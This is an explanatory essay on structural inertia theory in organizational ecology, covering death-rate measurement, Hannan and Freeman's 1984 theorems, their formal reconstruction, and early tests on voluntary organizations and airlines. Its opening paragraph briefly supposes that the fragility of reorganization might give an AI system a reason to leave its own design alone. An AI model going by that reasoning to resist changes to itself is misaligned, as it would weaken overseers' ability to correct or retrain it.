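# Structural inertia theory: does reorganizing a working organization raise its risk of failure, and would the same hold for AI systems?

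## Before 1984: why new organizations fail more often than old ones

Structural inertia theory belongs to organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how organizations form and die out, partly with models from population biology. Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory in 1984. Its central question is whether rebuilding an old organization makes it as fragile as a new one. Later writers have asked whether rebuilding a working AI system would also make it fragile, which might give the system a reason to leave its own design alone.

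The theory builds on two earlier arguments. In 1965, Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* that new organizations die at a higher rate than old ones. In 1977, Hannan and Freeman argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* that populations of organizations change mostly because some organizations die and different ones replace them. Both arguments are about death rates, so we start with how sociologists measure them.

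### Measuring organizational death

The basic measure is the hazard of mortality, or death rate, which is the rate of failure, per unit of time, among organizations still alive at a given moment. If T is the age at which an organization dies, its hazard at age a is the limit of P(a ≤ T < a + d | T ≥ a) / d as the interval d shrinks to zero. The condition T ≥ a restricts the calculation to organizations that survived to age a.

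Researchers often work with yearly or monthly counts. In an invented example, 100 firms open on the same day and an analyst follows them for three years. On the last day of the second year, larger rivals absorb eight of them.

| Year | Alive at the start | Disband | Absorbed | Yearly death rate, disbanding only | Yearly death rate, mergers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
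| 2 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The six firms that disband in the third year are 6 percent of the original hundred, but the hazard that year is 10 percent, because only sixty firms were still operating at the start of the year.

Fifty-four firms are still alive when the data end, so nobody knows at what age they will die. Statisticians call such observations censored. An analyst who dropped them would have only short-lived firms left and would conclude that every firm fails within three years. The usual methods instead count each survivor as at risk until the last day of observation and assume nothing about what happens to it afterwards. Researchers who want the rate of disbanding alone can also treat the eight absorbed firms as censored on the day of the merger. In the example, the death rate falls every year if mergers are left out, but rises and then falls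 if they are counted as deaths.

Early ecologists defined death broadly. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, a review of the field's first years, listed dissolution, absorption by merger and "radical transformation" as forms of mortality. If radical transformation counts as a death, it raises the death rate by definition, and no data could show otherwise. A test of whether reorganization is dangerous must therefore record the reorganization and the end of the organization as separate events. Mergers also need separate treatment, because a firm may sell itself when it is failing or when it is doing well and a buyer has made a good offer.

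### Stinchcombe's reasons

Stinchcombe's long chapter is about the relation between organizations and the society around them, and only about three pages of it discuss newness. In those pages he proposed as a general rule that new organizations fail at a higher rate than old ones, a tendency he called the liability of newness.

Part of his explanation is internal to the organization: people in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody there has filled before. A teller who joins an old bank branch can watch the other tellers, but the staff of a new bank must first work out what a teller's job is. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, stressed the time and effort that people spend on coordinating these roles and getting used to one another. The members of a new organization are also often strangers, and Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability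 of newness" revisited*, count managing relations among them as one of the main difficulties in Stinchcombe's account, along with the need to assemble resources quickly. They also point to his argument that a new organization has no established routines for dividing the work or rewarding people who do it well, so its members have to improvise.

A new firm also has no settled ties with customers and suppliers, and it competes with older firms whose clients already know them. Singh and Lumsden name the failure to win business from established competitors as one of the key factors in the death of new organizations.

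These reasons concern things that a new organization lacks and usually acquires later, rather than age itself, so an old organization could in principle lose some of them again. Suppose a forty-year-old firm redefines its jobs, puts together people who have never worked with each other and discards its procedures. Its staff would have to learn new roles and work out new routines, much as a start-up's staff do, though the firm might well keep its customers, suppliers and bank credit. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman extended the argument to reorganization, claiming that changing an organization's core features raises its risk of failure back toward that of a new organization.

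### The first estimates

For about fifteen years, the liability of newness rested mainly on argument. In 1982 Carroll and Jacques Delacroix published estimates of death rates for newspapers in Argentina and Ireland. In 1983 Freeman, Carroll and Hannan did the same for national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishing companies, and Carroll published results for a mix of retail, wholesale and manufacturing organizations. According to Carroll's review, the death rate fell with age across these studies. He noted one possible exception, a preliminary analysis of trade associations in which the rate seemed to rise with age.

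These researchers settled on Makeham's law as their baseline model. Actuaries had used it for human deaths, where the risk climbs with age. For organizations the age term has the opposite sign, and the death rate at age a can be written as

r(a) = α + βe^(−γa), with α, β and γ all positive.

Here α is the death rate that organizations approach as they age, β is the extra risk at founding, and γ sets how fast that extra risk declines. With invented values of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 per year, the death rate is 0.20 a year at founding, about 0.105 at age two and about 0.051 at age ten. Most of the extra risk is gone within a few years, after which ageing lowers the death rate very little.

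New organizations are usually small, so they may fail more often because of their size rather than their age. Freeman, Carroll and Hannan found separate liabilities of smallness and bigness, but age still mattered after they controlled for size, historical period and differences between organizations. The strength of the age effect depended on whether an organization dissolved or merged. These were observational studies of a few populations, and Singh and Lumsden thought it was still possible that failure rates fall with age because weak organizations die first, not because any one organization becomes safer.

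Another problem is that the records begin too late. Business registries and trade directories include only organizations that lasted long enough to enter them. Yang and Aldrich argue that almost all the research after 1965 therefore missed the period that concerned Stinchcombe most, when founders are still trying to put an organization together. They used a panel study that began in 2005 by screening 31,845 people in the United States to find those who were starting a business. The study then recorded what the founders did month by month. The risk of failure in the early life of these ventures was much higher than earlier research had found. Few of the conditions present at the start affected survival. The founders' later actions mattered much more, particularly raising further money, establishing routines and gaining public recognition for the venture. This fits Stinchcombe's reasons well,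 since it links survival to building a working organization rather than to when it was founded.

### Other ways in which risk may vary with age

Studies after 1984 found populations in which the death rate did not simply fall with age. In one pattern, called the liability of adolescence, the risk starts low, rises to a peak and then declines. The usual explanation is that founders begin with a stock of money and goodwill, which protects the organization for a while even if it is doing badly. Xiang found this pattern among Swedish joint-stock companies founded in nine separate years between 1899 and 1992, whose likelihood of exit rose until the age of six and fell afterwards. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, explained the same pattern differently. Many start-ups hire their first employees or deliver their first product months or years after the official founding. On this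 view, the risk peaks late because each of these steps is risky.

Under two further hypotheses, the death rate rises with age. Under the liability of obsolescence, an organization keeps the structure of its founding years while the world around it changes. Under the liability of senescence, it accumulates rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders that make it work less well. Ruef distinguishes the two by imagining an environment that never changes, where only senescence would add risk. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, tested several such processes together. It found strong support for senescence and for maturation, which makes organizations safer as they age, but weaker evidence for obsolescence. Maturation and senescence have opposite effects, so how the death rate changes with age in a given population may depend on which is stronger at each age. Prieto,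 Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020) also list the hypothesis that the risk does not depend on age.

Ruef also raises the possibility that some of what looks like senescence may be damage caused by attempts to transform old organizations. A researcher who recorded only each organization's age, and not what its managers did to it, could not distinguish this damage from the effects of aging.

### Replacement or adaptation

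In 1977, Hannan and Freeman took up a different problem, how to explain the variety among organizations. Most theorists of the time explained the structure of organizations by adaptation: managers look for threats and opportunities, choose a strategy and adjust the organization to fit. Hannan and Freeman accepted that managers do this, but doubted that it could account for most of the variety. They proposed that competition and selection explain much of it.

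Suppose a city has fifty general stores and, thirty years later, fifty supermarkets instead. The grocers may have rebuilt their businesses one by one, or the general stores may have closed while other people opened supermarkets. In the second case, the city's retail trade has changed completely although hardly any individual business has. Researchers cannot tell which happened by counting stores at the beginning and end. They need to know when each store opened, changed and closed, which is why Hannan and Freeman asked sociologists to study whole populations of organizations.

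They supported the case with survival figures, which Carroll repeats. Of the firms on the Fortune 500 list in 1955, only 53.6 percent were still there in the same form in 1975, which is what a steady loss of about 3 percent a year would produce. Of the thousands of American firms in business during the Revolution, 13 survived in 1977 as autonomous companies and seven more as recognizable divisions of other companies. The figures show that large and old organizations are less permanent than they look, but they are better evidence of turnover than of replacement. A company can leave the Fortune 500 because it has shrunk, merged or changed its form, and the percentages don't measure how much the survivors had changed.

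The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that selection applies only to small businesses in competitive markets, since large organizations rarely die and society does not let schools go under. Carroll answered with a count of colleges in 16 American states, where 412 of 516 had died by 1927. He also cited the number of American school districts, which fell from 127,108 in 1930 to 15,174 in 1974. The colleges are the better reply, because the districts disappeared through consolidation and count as deaths only if a merger counts as a death.

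Selection can explain the mix of organizations, as Hannan and Freeman argued, only if organizations are slow to change. If the grocers could turn their shops into supermarkets whenever the market shifted, the mix of stores would follow the market without any store closing. So in 1977 Hannan and Freeman listed the pressures that hold a structure in place. Investments in plant, equipment and specialized staff are hard to move to other uses. Leaders receive only part of the information about what happens inside and around the organization. A reorganization redistributes resources among departments, so those that stand to lose resist at once, while the benefits are general and arrive later. Agreed standards rule out some options before anyone considers them. Few research universities, for example, would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching. Laws can keep an organization from entering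 or leaving a market, and an organization that breaks with what the public expects can lose its legitimacy. Finally, a strategy that is sensible for one organization may stop being sensible once many competitors adopt it.

These pressures explain why deep reorganizations seldom begin, but not what happens to an organization whose managers overcome the resistance and complete one. If such organizations generally did well, selection would favour those that change easily, and inertia should become rare over time.

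## 1984: Hannan and Freeman's theory and its model of reorganization

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman assumed that organizations change slowly and drew conclusions from this about selection. In their 1984 paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, they argued that selection also produces this slowness, because the organizations that survive tend to be hard to change. They stated the theory as ten numbered assumptions and five theorems, so readers can tell which claims they assumed and which they derived.

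### How selection produces inertia

The first assumption is that selection favours reliable and accountable organizations, which in this literature means only that they die at a lower rate than organizations without these features. Larsen and Lomi (1999), in *Resetting the Clock*, describe a reliable organization as one that delivers goods or services of steady quality, on time and at the expected price. An accountable organization can document how it used its resources and can convince members, investors and clients that it reached its decisions by a rational procedure. Hannan and Freeman thought that clients would often pay extra for these qualities. A patient who needs an operation wants to know that the hospital will have a surgeon and a clean theatre on the day, even if a group of doctors assembled for the occasion would charge less.

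Reliability and accountability in turn require a structure that the organization can reproduce from one day to the next. When a shift ends or a nurse leaves the job, whoever takes over has to do the same work by the same rules. Routines make this possible because staff can repeat them without working them out again. It also helps if members and clients take the organization's goals and procedures for granted, which sociologists call institutionalization.

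The third assumption is that whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change. Nurses who take a procedure for granted don't look for alternatives, and managers who want a different one must first break a shared habit. Hannan and Freeman concluded, as their first theorem, that selection favours organizations whose structures have high inertia.

In Hannan and Freeman's argument, organizations survive because they are reliable, and the routines that make them reliable also make them rigid. Inertia therefore need not be useful in itself. This would explain why flexible organizations have not replaced rigid ones, since an organization would have to give up some of the routine that keeps its clients and investors satisfied to become more flexible. Larsen and Lomi point out that this fits badly with the usual textbook advice, which treats flexibility as the key to long-term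 survival.

Hannan and Freeman's fourth assumption was that structures become easier to reproduce as organizations grow older. They derived two more theorems, that inertia rises with age and that death rates fall with age. The second is Stinchcombe's liability of newness, which here follows from other claims.

### Inertia is relative to the environment

Hannan and Freeman defined a structure as having high inertia if the organization reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change. An organization with high inertia may therefore still change a good deal. For example, a retailer that needs two years to replace its product range is fast enough for a market that shifts every ten years, but it has high inertia in a market that shifts every eighteen months, where each new range reaches the shops after demand has changed.

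Hannan and Freeman also compared how fast an organization can change with how fast people can set up new ones. If a competitor can open a chain of shops in six months, the retailer's two years is slow even in a fairly calm market, because newcomers will meet the new demand before the retailer is ready.

To measure inertia, a researcher therefore needs to know both how often organizations changed and how fast their environment changed over the same period. Environmental change is harder to observe. Managers also cannot predict the environment well, so an organization may survive a major reorganization and find that its new structure fits conditions that no longer exist.

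Other ecologists have put more weight on adaptation. In their Red Queen theory, existing organizations keep adjusting to their rivals, whereas inertia theory explains change in a population mainly by the arrival of new organizations that fit current conditions. *Fit by founding, fit by adjustment* finds that some conclusions of the two theories contradict each other, and resolves the contradictions by defining "environmental change" and "adaptation" more narrowly. Both theories can then be right, but each covers fewer cases than its original wording suggested.

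### Core and periphery

Hannan and Freeman did not claim that every change is dangerous. They limited the strong claims to four core features, which they gave in this order:

1. The organization's stated goals, on which it bases its claim to public support and other resources.
2. Its forms of authority, including what members receive in exchange for their work.
3. Its core technology, including the equipment it has bought and the skills its members have learned.
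4. Its marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning the kinds of clients it serves and the ways it attracts resources.

A charitable hospital would change its goals if it became a for-profit business, and its forms of authority if its doctors went from being partners to employees. It would change its core technology if it replaced surgery with drug treatment, and its marketing strategy if it sought wealthy foreign patients instead of local ones.

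Everything else is periphery, including the number of departments in the hospital, the number of management levels between the director and the wards, and who sends which reports to whom. Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to change these features more easily and with less danger. Some peripheral arrangements also protect the core. For example, a hospital that shares a laboratory with a neighbouring hospital can absorb a sudden rise in demand without reorganizing its own work.

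Without the list, a researcher could call a change "core" whenever the organization died afterwards and "peripheral" whenever it survived, and no result would count against the theory. Even with the list, some changes are hard to classify. A hospital that adds a second emergency department has changed its number of subunits, which is peripheral, but if the new department brings in a different kind of patient, the hospital has arguably also changed its marketing strategy, which is core.

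### The model of reorganization

Hannan and Freeman described reorganization as movement between four states.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Old structure | Reorganizing; dead |
| Reorganizing | New structure; old structure again; dead |
| New structure | Dead, or a further reorganization |
| Dead | None |

Each arrow from one state to another has its own rate, defined in the same way as a death rate. The fourth theorem is that the death rate is higher from the reorganizing state than from the old structure or, in Hannan and Freeman's wording, that attempts at reorganization increase death rates. They derived it from their first assumption, that selection favours reliability, and the assumption that trying to reorganize lowers reliability.

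The hospital that turns its partners into employees shows how reliability can drop. For some months, the old partners' committee no longer decides on staffing and the new medical director does not yet have the authority to do so. Two sets of rules for pay and rosters are in use at once, and doctors spend time on contracts that they used to spend on patients. These problems arise even if salaried medicine is a better system. The theorem is about the danger of reorganizing, which an organization has to survive before it can benefit from the new structure.

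The model treats reorganizing as a separate state. To test the fourth theorem properly, researchers therefore need to know when attempts began, including unfinished ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organizations begin a core change. Of these, 60 complete it, 25 give up and return to the old structure, and 15 die during the attempt. A register that records only completed changes will show 60 reorganizations and no deaths during the attempt. It will also list the 15 dead organizations as having died under their old structure, making it look more dangerous to keep the old structure than it really was.

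### Size and complexity

The fifth assumption is that inertia increases with size among organizations of the same class. A small firm may do little more than carry out its owner's wishes, so the owner can start changing it immediately, while a large firm works through formal rules and delegated authority. Hannan and Freeman also assumed that death rates fall with size, since a large organization usually has reserves to survive a bad year.

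Small organizations should therefore attempt core changes more often and die more often while attempting them. These two tendencies have opposite effects on how many small organizations end up with a new structure, so the assumptions do not determine whether small or large organizations do so more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 small firms attempt a core change over a decade and 20 of them die, while 25 of 100 large firms attempt one and 5 die. Ignoring all other deaths, 20 firms in each group end up with a new structure. With slightly different death rates, either group could have more.

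A survey of the survivors would not show what happened either, because it would leave out the 20 small firms that died trying to change. It would find that 20 of the 80 remaining small firms had changed, or 25 percent, against 20 of the 95 remaining large ones, or 21 percent, so the small firms would look only a little more adaptable.

Hannan and Freeman's fifth theorem states that complexity increases the risk of death due to reorganization. Following the economist Herbert Simon, they called a structure simple if its units sit inside one another like nested boxes, so that an adjustment in one unit affects only the others in its box. In a complex structure, links run across the whole organization, so a change in one department forces changes in several others, each of which takes time. Hannan modelled this process in detail with later co-authors. The theorem follows from the assumptions that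 complexity lengthens reorganization and that the death rate rises the longer a reorganization lasts.

The second of these assumptions can take the form of an exponential. If u is the time since the reorganization began, the death rate while it lasts is

r(u) = δe^(ηu), with δ and η both positive.

Here δ is the death rate at the start of the reorganization and η sets how fast that rate grows. With invented values of δ = 0.05 and η = 0.5 per year, an organization has about a 6 percent chance of dying before it completes a one-year reorganization. The chance rises to about 16 percent if the reorganization takes two years and about 47 percent if it takes four. Each doubling of the time more than doubles the risk, so complexity that prolongs a reorganization can raise the risk much more than proportionally.

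### Resetting the clock

The paper's best-known claim is its eighth assumption, that structural reorganization produces a liability of newness. An established organization that reorganizes must solve Stinchcombe's problems of newness again, including, as Larsen and Lomi note, how to deal with people who exploit the trust of others. Ecologists say that a core change resets the organization's clock.

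The formula is Makeham's law again, with the clock restarted from zero at the date of the change. If the organization makes a core change at age c, its death rate from then on is

r(a) = α + βe^(−γ(a − c)), for a ≥ c.

The organization keeps its name and its founding date, but its risk is that of a new organization with the same structure.

As an invented example, let α = 0.02, β = 0.10 and γ = 0.3 per year. A new firm then has a death rate of 0.12 a year. By age 20, almost all the extra risk has gone and the rate is about 0.020. If the firm then makes a core change and the clock resets completely, the rate jumps back to 0.12. The table compares 100 such firms that leave their structure alone with 100 whose clock resets at age 20.

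| Years after age 20 | Yearly death rate, no change | Yearly death rate, clock reset | Alive, no change | Alive, clock reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.094 | 98 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 90 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 82 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 67 | 48 |

After ten years the two death rates are close again, but the reset has still lowered the firm's chance of surviving that long. The extra risk, added up over all later years, is β/γ, or one third, so the reset multiplies the chance of surviving to any distant date by about e^(−1/3), or 0.72. If the extra risk faded twice as fast (γ = 0.6), or if the initial jump were half as large, the factor would be about 0.85. The example assumes that the new structure is no better than the old one. A better structure would have a lower α, and whether that makes up for the reset depends on how much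 lower it is and how long the firm expects to be in business.

The death rate falls with time in this formula and rises in the one for reorganizations in progress. The two are compatible if they describe successive phases, with the risk rising during the reorganization and starting to fall once the new structure is in place. A researcher who knows only when the change began might then see the death rate rise for a year or two and fall afterwards, much as in the liability of adolescence.

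### What protects an old organization?

Hannan and Freeman saw that studying reorganization could also help explain the liability of newness. Old organizations might be safer because their roles and routines are settled, or because the public, the authorities and their business partners have come to accept them. Comparing organizations by age alone cannot separate these explanations, since routines and acceptance both tend to grow with age.

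A reorganization that leaves the stated goals alone can show whether age protects an organization through its routines or through its public legitimacy. Suppose a fifty-year-old hospital replaces its whole system of authority but goes on treating the same patients for the same declared purpose. If routines protect it, its risk of failure should rise to that of a new hospital, because the old routines are gone. If legitimacy protects it, its risk should keep falling with age, because the hospital is still what the public takes it to be. A change of goals would be less informative because it threatens legitimacy and usually disrupts routines as well, so both explanations predict a higher death rate.

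The test is harder to apply in practice, because broken routines may reduce legitimacy too. A hospital in internal disorder will cancel operations and lose records, and patients and regulators will notice. A partial reset of the clock is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that both kinds of protection are at work or that the managers saved some of the old routines. Still, the proposal gives researchers a reason to record what kind of change each organization made, not just that it changed.

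### Rescue attempts

Many reorganizations begin because an organization is already in trouble. Hannan and Freeman cited the organization theorist James March, who observed in 1981 that organizations in bad times take bigger and bigger risks. According to March, these risks can raise their chances of surviving the present crisis but also reduce their life expectancy.

A drastic rescue can raise a firm's chance of surviving a crisis and still lower its life expectancy. In another invented example, a firm in crisis has a 40 percent chance of surviving if it does nothing unusual. If it survives, its death rate will be 2 percent a year, so it will last 50 more years on average. Its life expectancy going into the crisis is therefore 40 percent of 50, or 20 years. A drastic rescue would raise its chance of surviving to 60 percent, but would use up its reserves and leave it with a death rate of 5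 percent a year, or 20 more years on average. Its life expectancy would then be 60 percent of 20, or 12 years.

For about the first thirteen years after the crisis, the firms that tried the rescue have more survivors than the cautious firms. After that, they have fewer. A five-year study of these firms would therefore find that rescues help them survive, and a thirty-year study would find the opposite.

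The fourth theorem reverses the order, since an organization that reorganizes may accept a higher risk of failure now in exchange for a lower one later. In both cases, saying that an action "raises the chance of survival" means little without a date. March's remark also implies that organizations that reorganize are often weaker to begin with, so a simple comparison with the others would attribute to reorganization some failures that would have happened anyway.

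### Do the theorems follow?

*A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* (Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues, 1994) translated Hannan and Freeman's 1984 paper into first-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building* (Kamps, 2000) reports the findings and reprints the original claims, which are shortened below.

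| Claim | Content | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | Selection favours reliable and accountable organizations | |
| Assumption 2 | Reliability and accountability require a reproducible structure | |
| Assumption 3 | High reproducibility creates strong inertia | |
| Theorem 1 | Selection favours organizations with high inertia | Assumptions 1, 2, 3 |
| Assumption 4 | Reproducibility rises with age | |
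| Theorem 2 | Inertia rises with age | Assumptions 2, 4 |
| Theorem 3 | Death rates fall with age | Assumption 4, Theorem 1 |
| Assumption 5 | Inertia rises with size within a class | |
| Assumption 6 | Attempting to reorganize lowers reliability | |
| Theorem 4 | Attempts to reorganize raise death rates | Assumptions 1, 6 |
| Assumption 7 | Death rates fall with size | |
| Assumption 8 | Reorganization produces a liability of newness | |
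| Assumption 9 | The death rate rises the longer a reorganization lasts | |
| Assumption 10 | Complexity lengthens reorganization | |
| Theorem 5 | Complexity raises the risk of death due to reorganization | Assumptions 9, 10 |

The most serious problem is in the first theorem, on which much of the rest depends. The assumptions lead from reliability to reproducibility and from reproducibility to inertia, so they support the conclusion that reliable organizations are inert. But the theorem requires the reverse, that inert organizations are reliable, because only then would inertia go with a lower death rate. For example, a charity could be highly inert because its founder's will forbids any change in how it operates, yet unreliable because its staff lose half the letters they receive. The three assumptions allow for such a charity, but selection is unlikely to favour it.

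Péli and colleagues closed the gap by adding the two missing implications, that greater inertia implies greater reproducibility and that greater reproducibility implies greater reliability. The proof then works for organizations that are not reorganizing. But, as Kamps notes, inertia, reproducibility and reliability now always rise and fall together, which Hannan and Freeman had not intended, and the theory applies to far fewer organizations. The change is also hard to reconcile with the pressures that Hannan and Freeman had listed in 1977. Laws, sunk investments and departmental politics can hold a structure in place without making anyone's work more reliable, so an organization may be inert for reasons that don't help it survive.

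*Back to inertia (2000)* argued that this repair was the wrong one. According to the paper, part of the 1994 translation did not reflect the original argument well, and a more faithful translation yields the first theorem from much weaker premises. The paper offers two such translations, which differ in how they interpret the build-up of inertia. But modest extensions of the two, using Stinchcombe's liability of newness as the example, had opposite implications for how death rates vary with age. The 1984 text is compatible with both translations. The third theorem, that death rates fall with age, therefore depends on a reading that the text does not settle, so populations in which older organizations die faster are weaker evidence against the theory than they first seem.

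The fourth theorem fared better in the formal version, where the reliability of a reorganizing organization declines for as long as the reorganization lasts, and its chance of survival declines with it. This compares the organization with its own earlier state. The comparison with organizations that don't reorganize follows from the third theorem. If two organizations start out equally safe and only one reorganizes, that one becomes less safe over time while the other becomes safer.

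Kamps fed the premises to a program that searched for further theorems linking one property of an organization to another. It produced seventeen theorems, twelve more than the 1984 paper contains. One of them is that among organizations of the same class that are not reorganizing, larger ones are more likely to survive. Hannan and Freeman had assumed this separately, but in the repaired theory it follows from the other premises.

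He was also surprised that the theory implies organizations cannot shrink without reorganizing. An organization's inertia increases with time as long as it does not reorganize, and smaller organizations have less inertia than larger ones of the same class. If an organization shrank without reorganizing, its inertia would have to both increase and decrease, which is a contradiction. A hospital that fails to replace three retiring nurses would therefore be reorganizing, and would face all the dangers that the fourth theorem attributes to reorganization. Kamps concluded that the flaw lies in the theory and not in the translation into logic, because the premises seemed to him to match the published assumptions. The objections in *Back to inertia* make that conclusion less certain. The simplest remedy would be to say that inertia usually rises with age and size, but first-order logic has no convenient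 way to express "usually".

Kamps also noticed that Hannan and Freeman never used assumptions 5, 7 and 8 to derive anything. Assumption 8, that reorganization resets the clock, is an independent claim, and the fourth theorem stands without it. Evidence that reorganization is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that it resets the clock. If a reorganization doubled an organization's death rate for a year but left it well below the rate of a new organization, that would support the fourth theorem and count against assumption 8.

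### Selection over time

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) made the claim about selection more precise in *The evolution of inertia*. Their main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. This can happen without any organization becoming more rigid, if the flexible ones die sooner and leave a growing share of rigid ones. In a real industry, entrepreneurs keep founding new organizations with little inertia, so the median need not rise.

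Individual organizations may also become more rigid, and Larsen and Lomi traced how by treating the theory as a system of feedback loops. Inertia leads to fewer attempts at change, fewer attempts mean higher reliability, and higher reliability adds to inertia. Unchecked, this loop would make inertia grow exponentially. Larsen and Lomi found no clear explanation in the ecological literature of what would stop it, so they proposed one for their simulation model. The longer an organization goes without changing, the more pressure for change builds up inside it, until its managers make some attempts despite the resistance. Repeated attempts lower its reliability and restart the count of time since its last change. The effect of an attempt on inertia is partly random in the model, so some attempts leave the structure as rigid as before and others loosen it a great deal.

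## 1986 to 1992: the first tests disagree

Researchers first tested the 1984 theory between 1986 and 1992, using records of changes and failures among voluntary organizations in Toronto, American airlines, and savings institutions in California. Some core changes raised the death rate among the Toronto organizations. Changes at the airlines had no clear effect on the death rate, and several changes at the California institutions lowered it.

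### Voluntary organizations in Toronto

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, credit the first test to Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker, who published *Organizational Change and Organizational Mortality* in 1986. Singh, House and Tucker studied voluntary social service organizations, which depend on sponsors for money and public standing. Organizations that changed their sponsor or service area failed more often afterwards, but those that changed their goals or structure did not.

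In a companion paper that year, *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, Singh, Tucker and House (1986) asked whether young organizations die more often because outsiders have not yet accepted them or because their members have not yet learned to work together. They found more support for the first explanation. They also found that organizations that replaced their chief executive had a lower death rate, which fits structural inertia theory if the chief executive is a peripheral feature.

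If outside acceptance is what protects an old organization, it makes sense that losing a sponsor is dangerous and changing the internal structure is not. The result for goals is harder to explain. In the 1984 theory, an organization bases its claim to public support on its stated goals, so changing them should be at least as dangerous as changing its sponsor. Some of the organizations may also have been failing already when they made these changes. A sponsor may leave because it sees that an organization is in trouble, and the records would then show a change of sponsor followed by a death that the change did not cause.

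How well the Toronto results fit the theory also depends on which features count as core. Kelly and Amburgey counted all four of the changes in the first paper as core, and two of those four raised the death rate. Singh himself classed structure as peripheral in a 1990 review of the field with Lumsden. That reclassification made the same data fit the theory considerably better, because two of three core changes now raised the death rate and neither of the two peripheral ones did.

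### Do older organizations change less?

The theory also predicts that organizations change their core less often as they age. Singh, Tucker and Agnes Meinhard tested this in 1988 on 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto, using records from 1970 to 1982. At first every kind of change seemed to become more common with age. Singh and Lumsden report that once the model included the time since each organization's last change, core changes such as a new sponsor became rarer with age, while peripheral changes such as a new chief executive became more common.

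The correction matters because a change becomes more likely the longer an organization has gone without one, and older organizations have had time to go many years without a change. If a model leaves out this waiting time, its effect shows up as an effect of age. The two sets of estimates also led to conflicting accounts of the paper. Kelly and Amburgey cite it as evidence that core change becomes more likely with age and describe their own airline results as inconsistent with it, while Singh and Lumsden describe the two studies as largely in agreement.

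Results from other populations were mixed:

- Older health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee, took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status.
- American business periodicals changed less often as they aged.
- Day care centres were most likely to change strategy at two points in their lives, once in adolescence and again much later.
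- Semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategy as they grew older.

The semiconductor result is weak evidence against the theory. An older company may be far from its first strategy and still change more slowly than a young one, because yearly changes can add up even if each is smaller than the last.

### Airlines before and after deregulation

Kelly and Amburgey wanted to test the causes and the consequences of core change in one population. They summarized the theory in a diagram whose main line runs as follows, with a plus sign where one thing increases the next and a minus sign where it reduces it:

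routines and institutionalization → (+) reproducible structure → (+) inertia → (−) attempts at core change → (+) failure

The diagram also has plus signs running from age and size to inertia.

Kelly and Amburgey chose American airlines because passengers and regulators demand that they be reliable, and because their environment changed on a known date. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they could charge. Deregulation ended these controls on October 24, 1978. The study covered the 136 airlines with usable data on size, out of 178 that had received certificates by 1985. It followed each airline from June 1962 or its founding until it failed or until June 1985.

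They recorded changes in what an airline carried and in what its parent company owned. An airline became a generalist when it moved from one product to several, for example by adding freight to passengers, and a specialist when it cut back to one. Similarly, buying a first subsidiary counted as a move towards generalism, and selling all subsidiaries counted as a move towards specialism. There were 89 changes in all. Most airlines made none, while a few made several.

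Kelly and Amburgey expected deregulation to make these changes more common, but airlines became less likely to make three of the four kinds. Once the model included each airline's earlier changes, the decline remained only for buying and selling subsidiaries. Kelly and Amburgey suggested that deregulation had created so many opportunities in flying that airlines invested there instead of in other businesses.

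Kelly and Amburgey took the result as evidence against inertia theory, but it can also be read as support. Firms that mostly carry on as before when their industry's rules suddenly change have high inertia by the 1984 definition. The study also missed much of what airlines did after 1978, including three changes that Kelly and Amburgey mention themselves, which were the switch from linear routes to hubs, frequent-flyer programs, and labor agreements with two tiers of pay. The labor agreements changed what members received for their work, which Hannan and Freeman list as part of an organization's core.

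Other predictions did better. Older airlines were less likely to drop to a single product or to diversify into new businesses. Larger airlines were less likely to add products, but size made no clear difference to other kinds of change. The theory had not predicted the strongest pattern, which was that an airline that had made one kind of change was much more likely to make the same kind again. Kelly and Amburgey called this momentum and proposed that inertia should include continuing along an established path as well as standing still. By that definition, an airline that buys its third hotel chain is showing inertia, even if it seems to be transforming itself.

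Some of this momentum may reflect lasting differences between airlines. An airline cannot cut back to a single product twice without adding products in between, and airlines that made many changes in one direction tended to make many in the other. A few airlines that kept adding and dropping cargo could therefore explain part of the pattern, even if no change made the next one more likely.

### Did change kill airlines?

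During the study 62 of the 136 airlines failed, counting those that another company acquired and absorbed. None of the four kinds of core change had a statistically significant effect on the death rate. Neither did merging with another airline, which Kelly and Amburgey classed as a peripheral change. Leaving out the acquired airlines did not affect the results.

The table converts their estimates into multipliers, where 2 means that each earlier change of that kind doubles the death rate. It treats the published coefficients as unstandardized effects on the logarithm of the death rate. The paper calls them standardized, but the coefficients for age are far too small to be standardized.

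| Earlier change | Estimated multiplier | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back to one product | 0.85 | 0.46 to 1.56 |
| Added products | 1.30 | 0.64 to 2.64 |
| Sold off subsidiaries | 2.05 | 0.69 to 6.11 |
| Diversified into other businesses | 0.60 | 0.26 to 1.39 |
| Merged with another airline | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.38 |

The ranges are wide. The estimate for selling subsidiaries is based on only ten sales and is compatible with anything from a fall of almost a third in the death rate to a sixfold rise. Kelly and Amburgey concluded that their results cast further doubt on the claim that major changes are dangerous. Their conclusion is fair for diversification, where the data rule out a large increase in the death rate, but much less so for selling subsidiaries.

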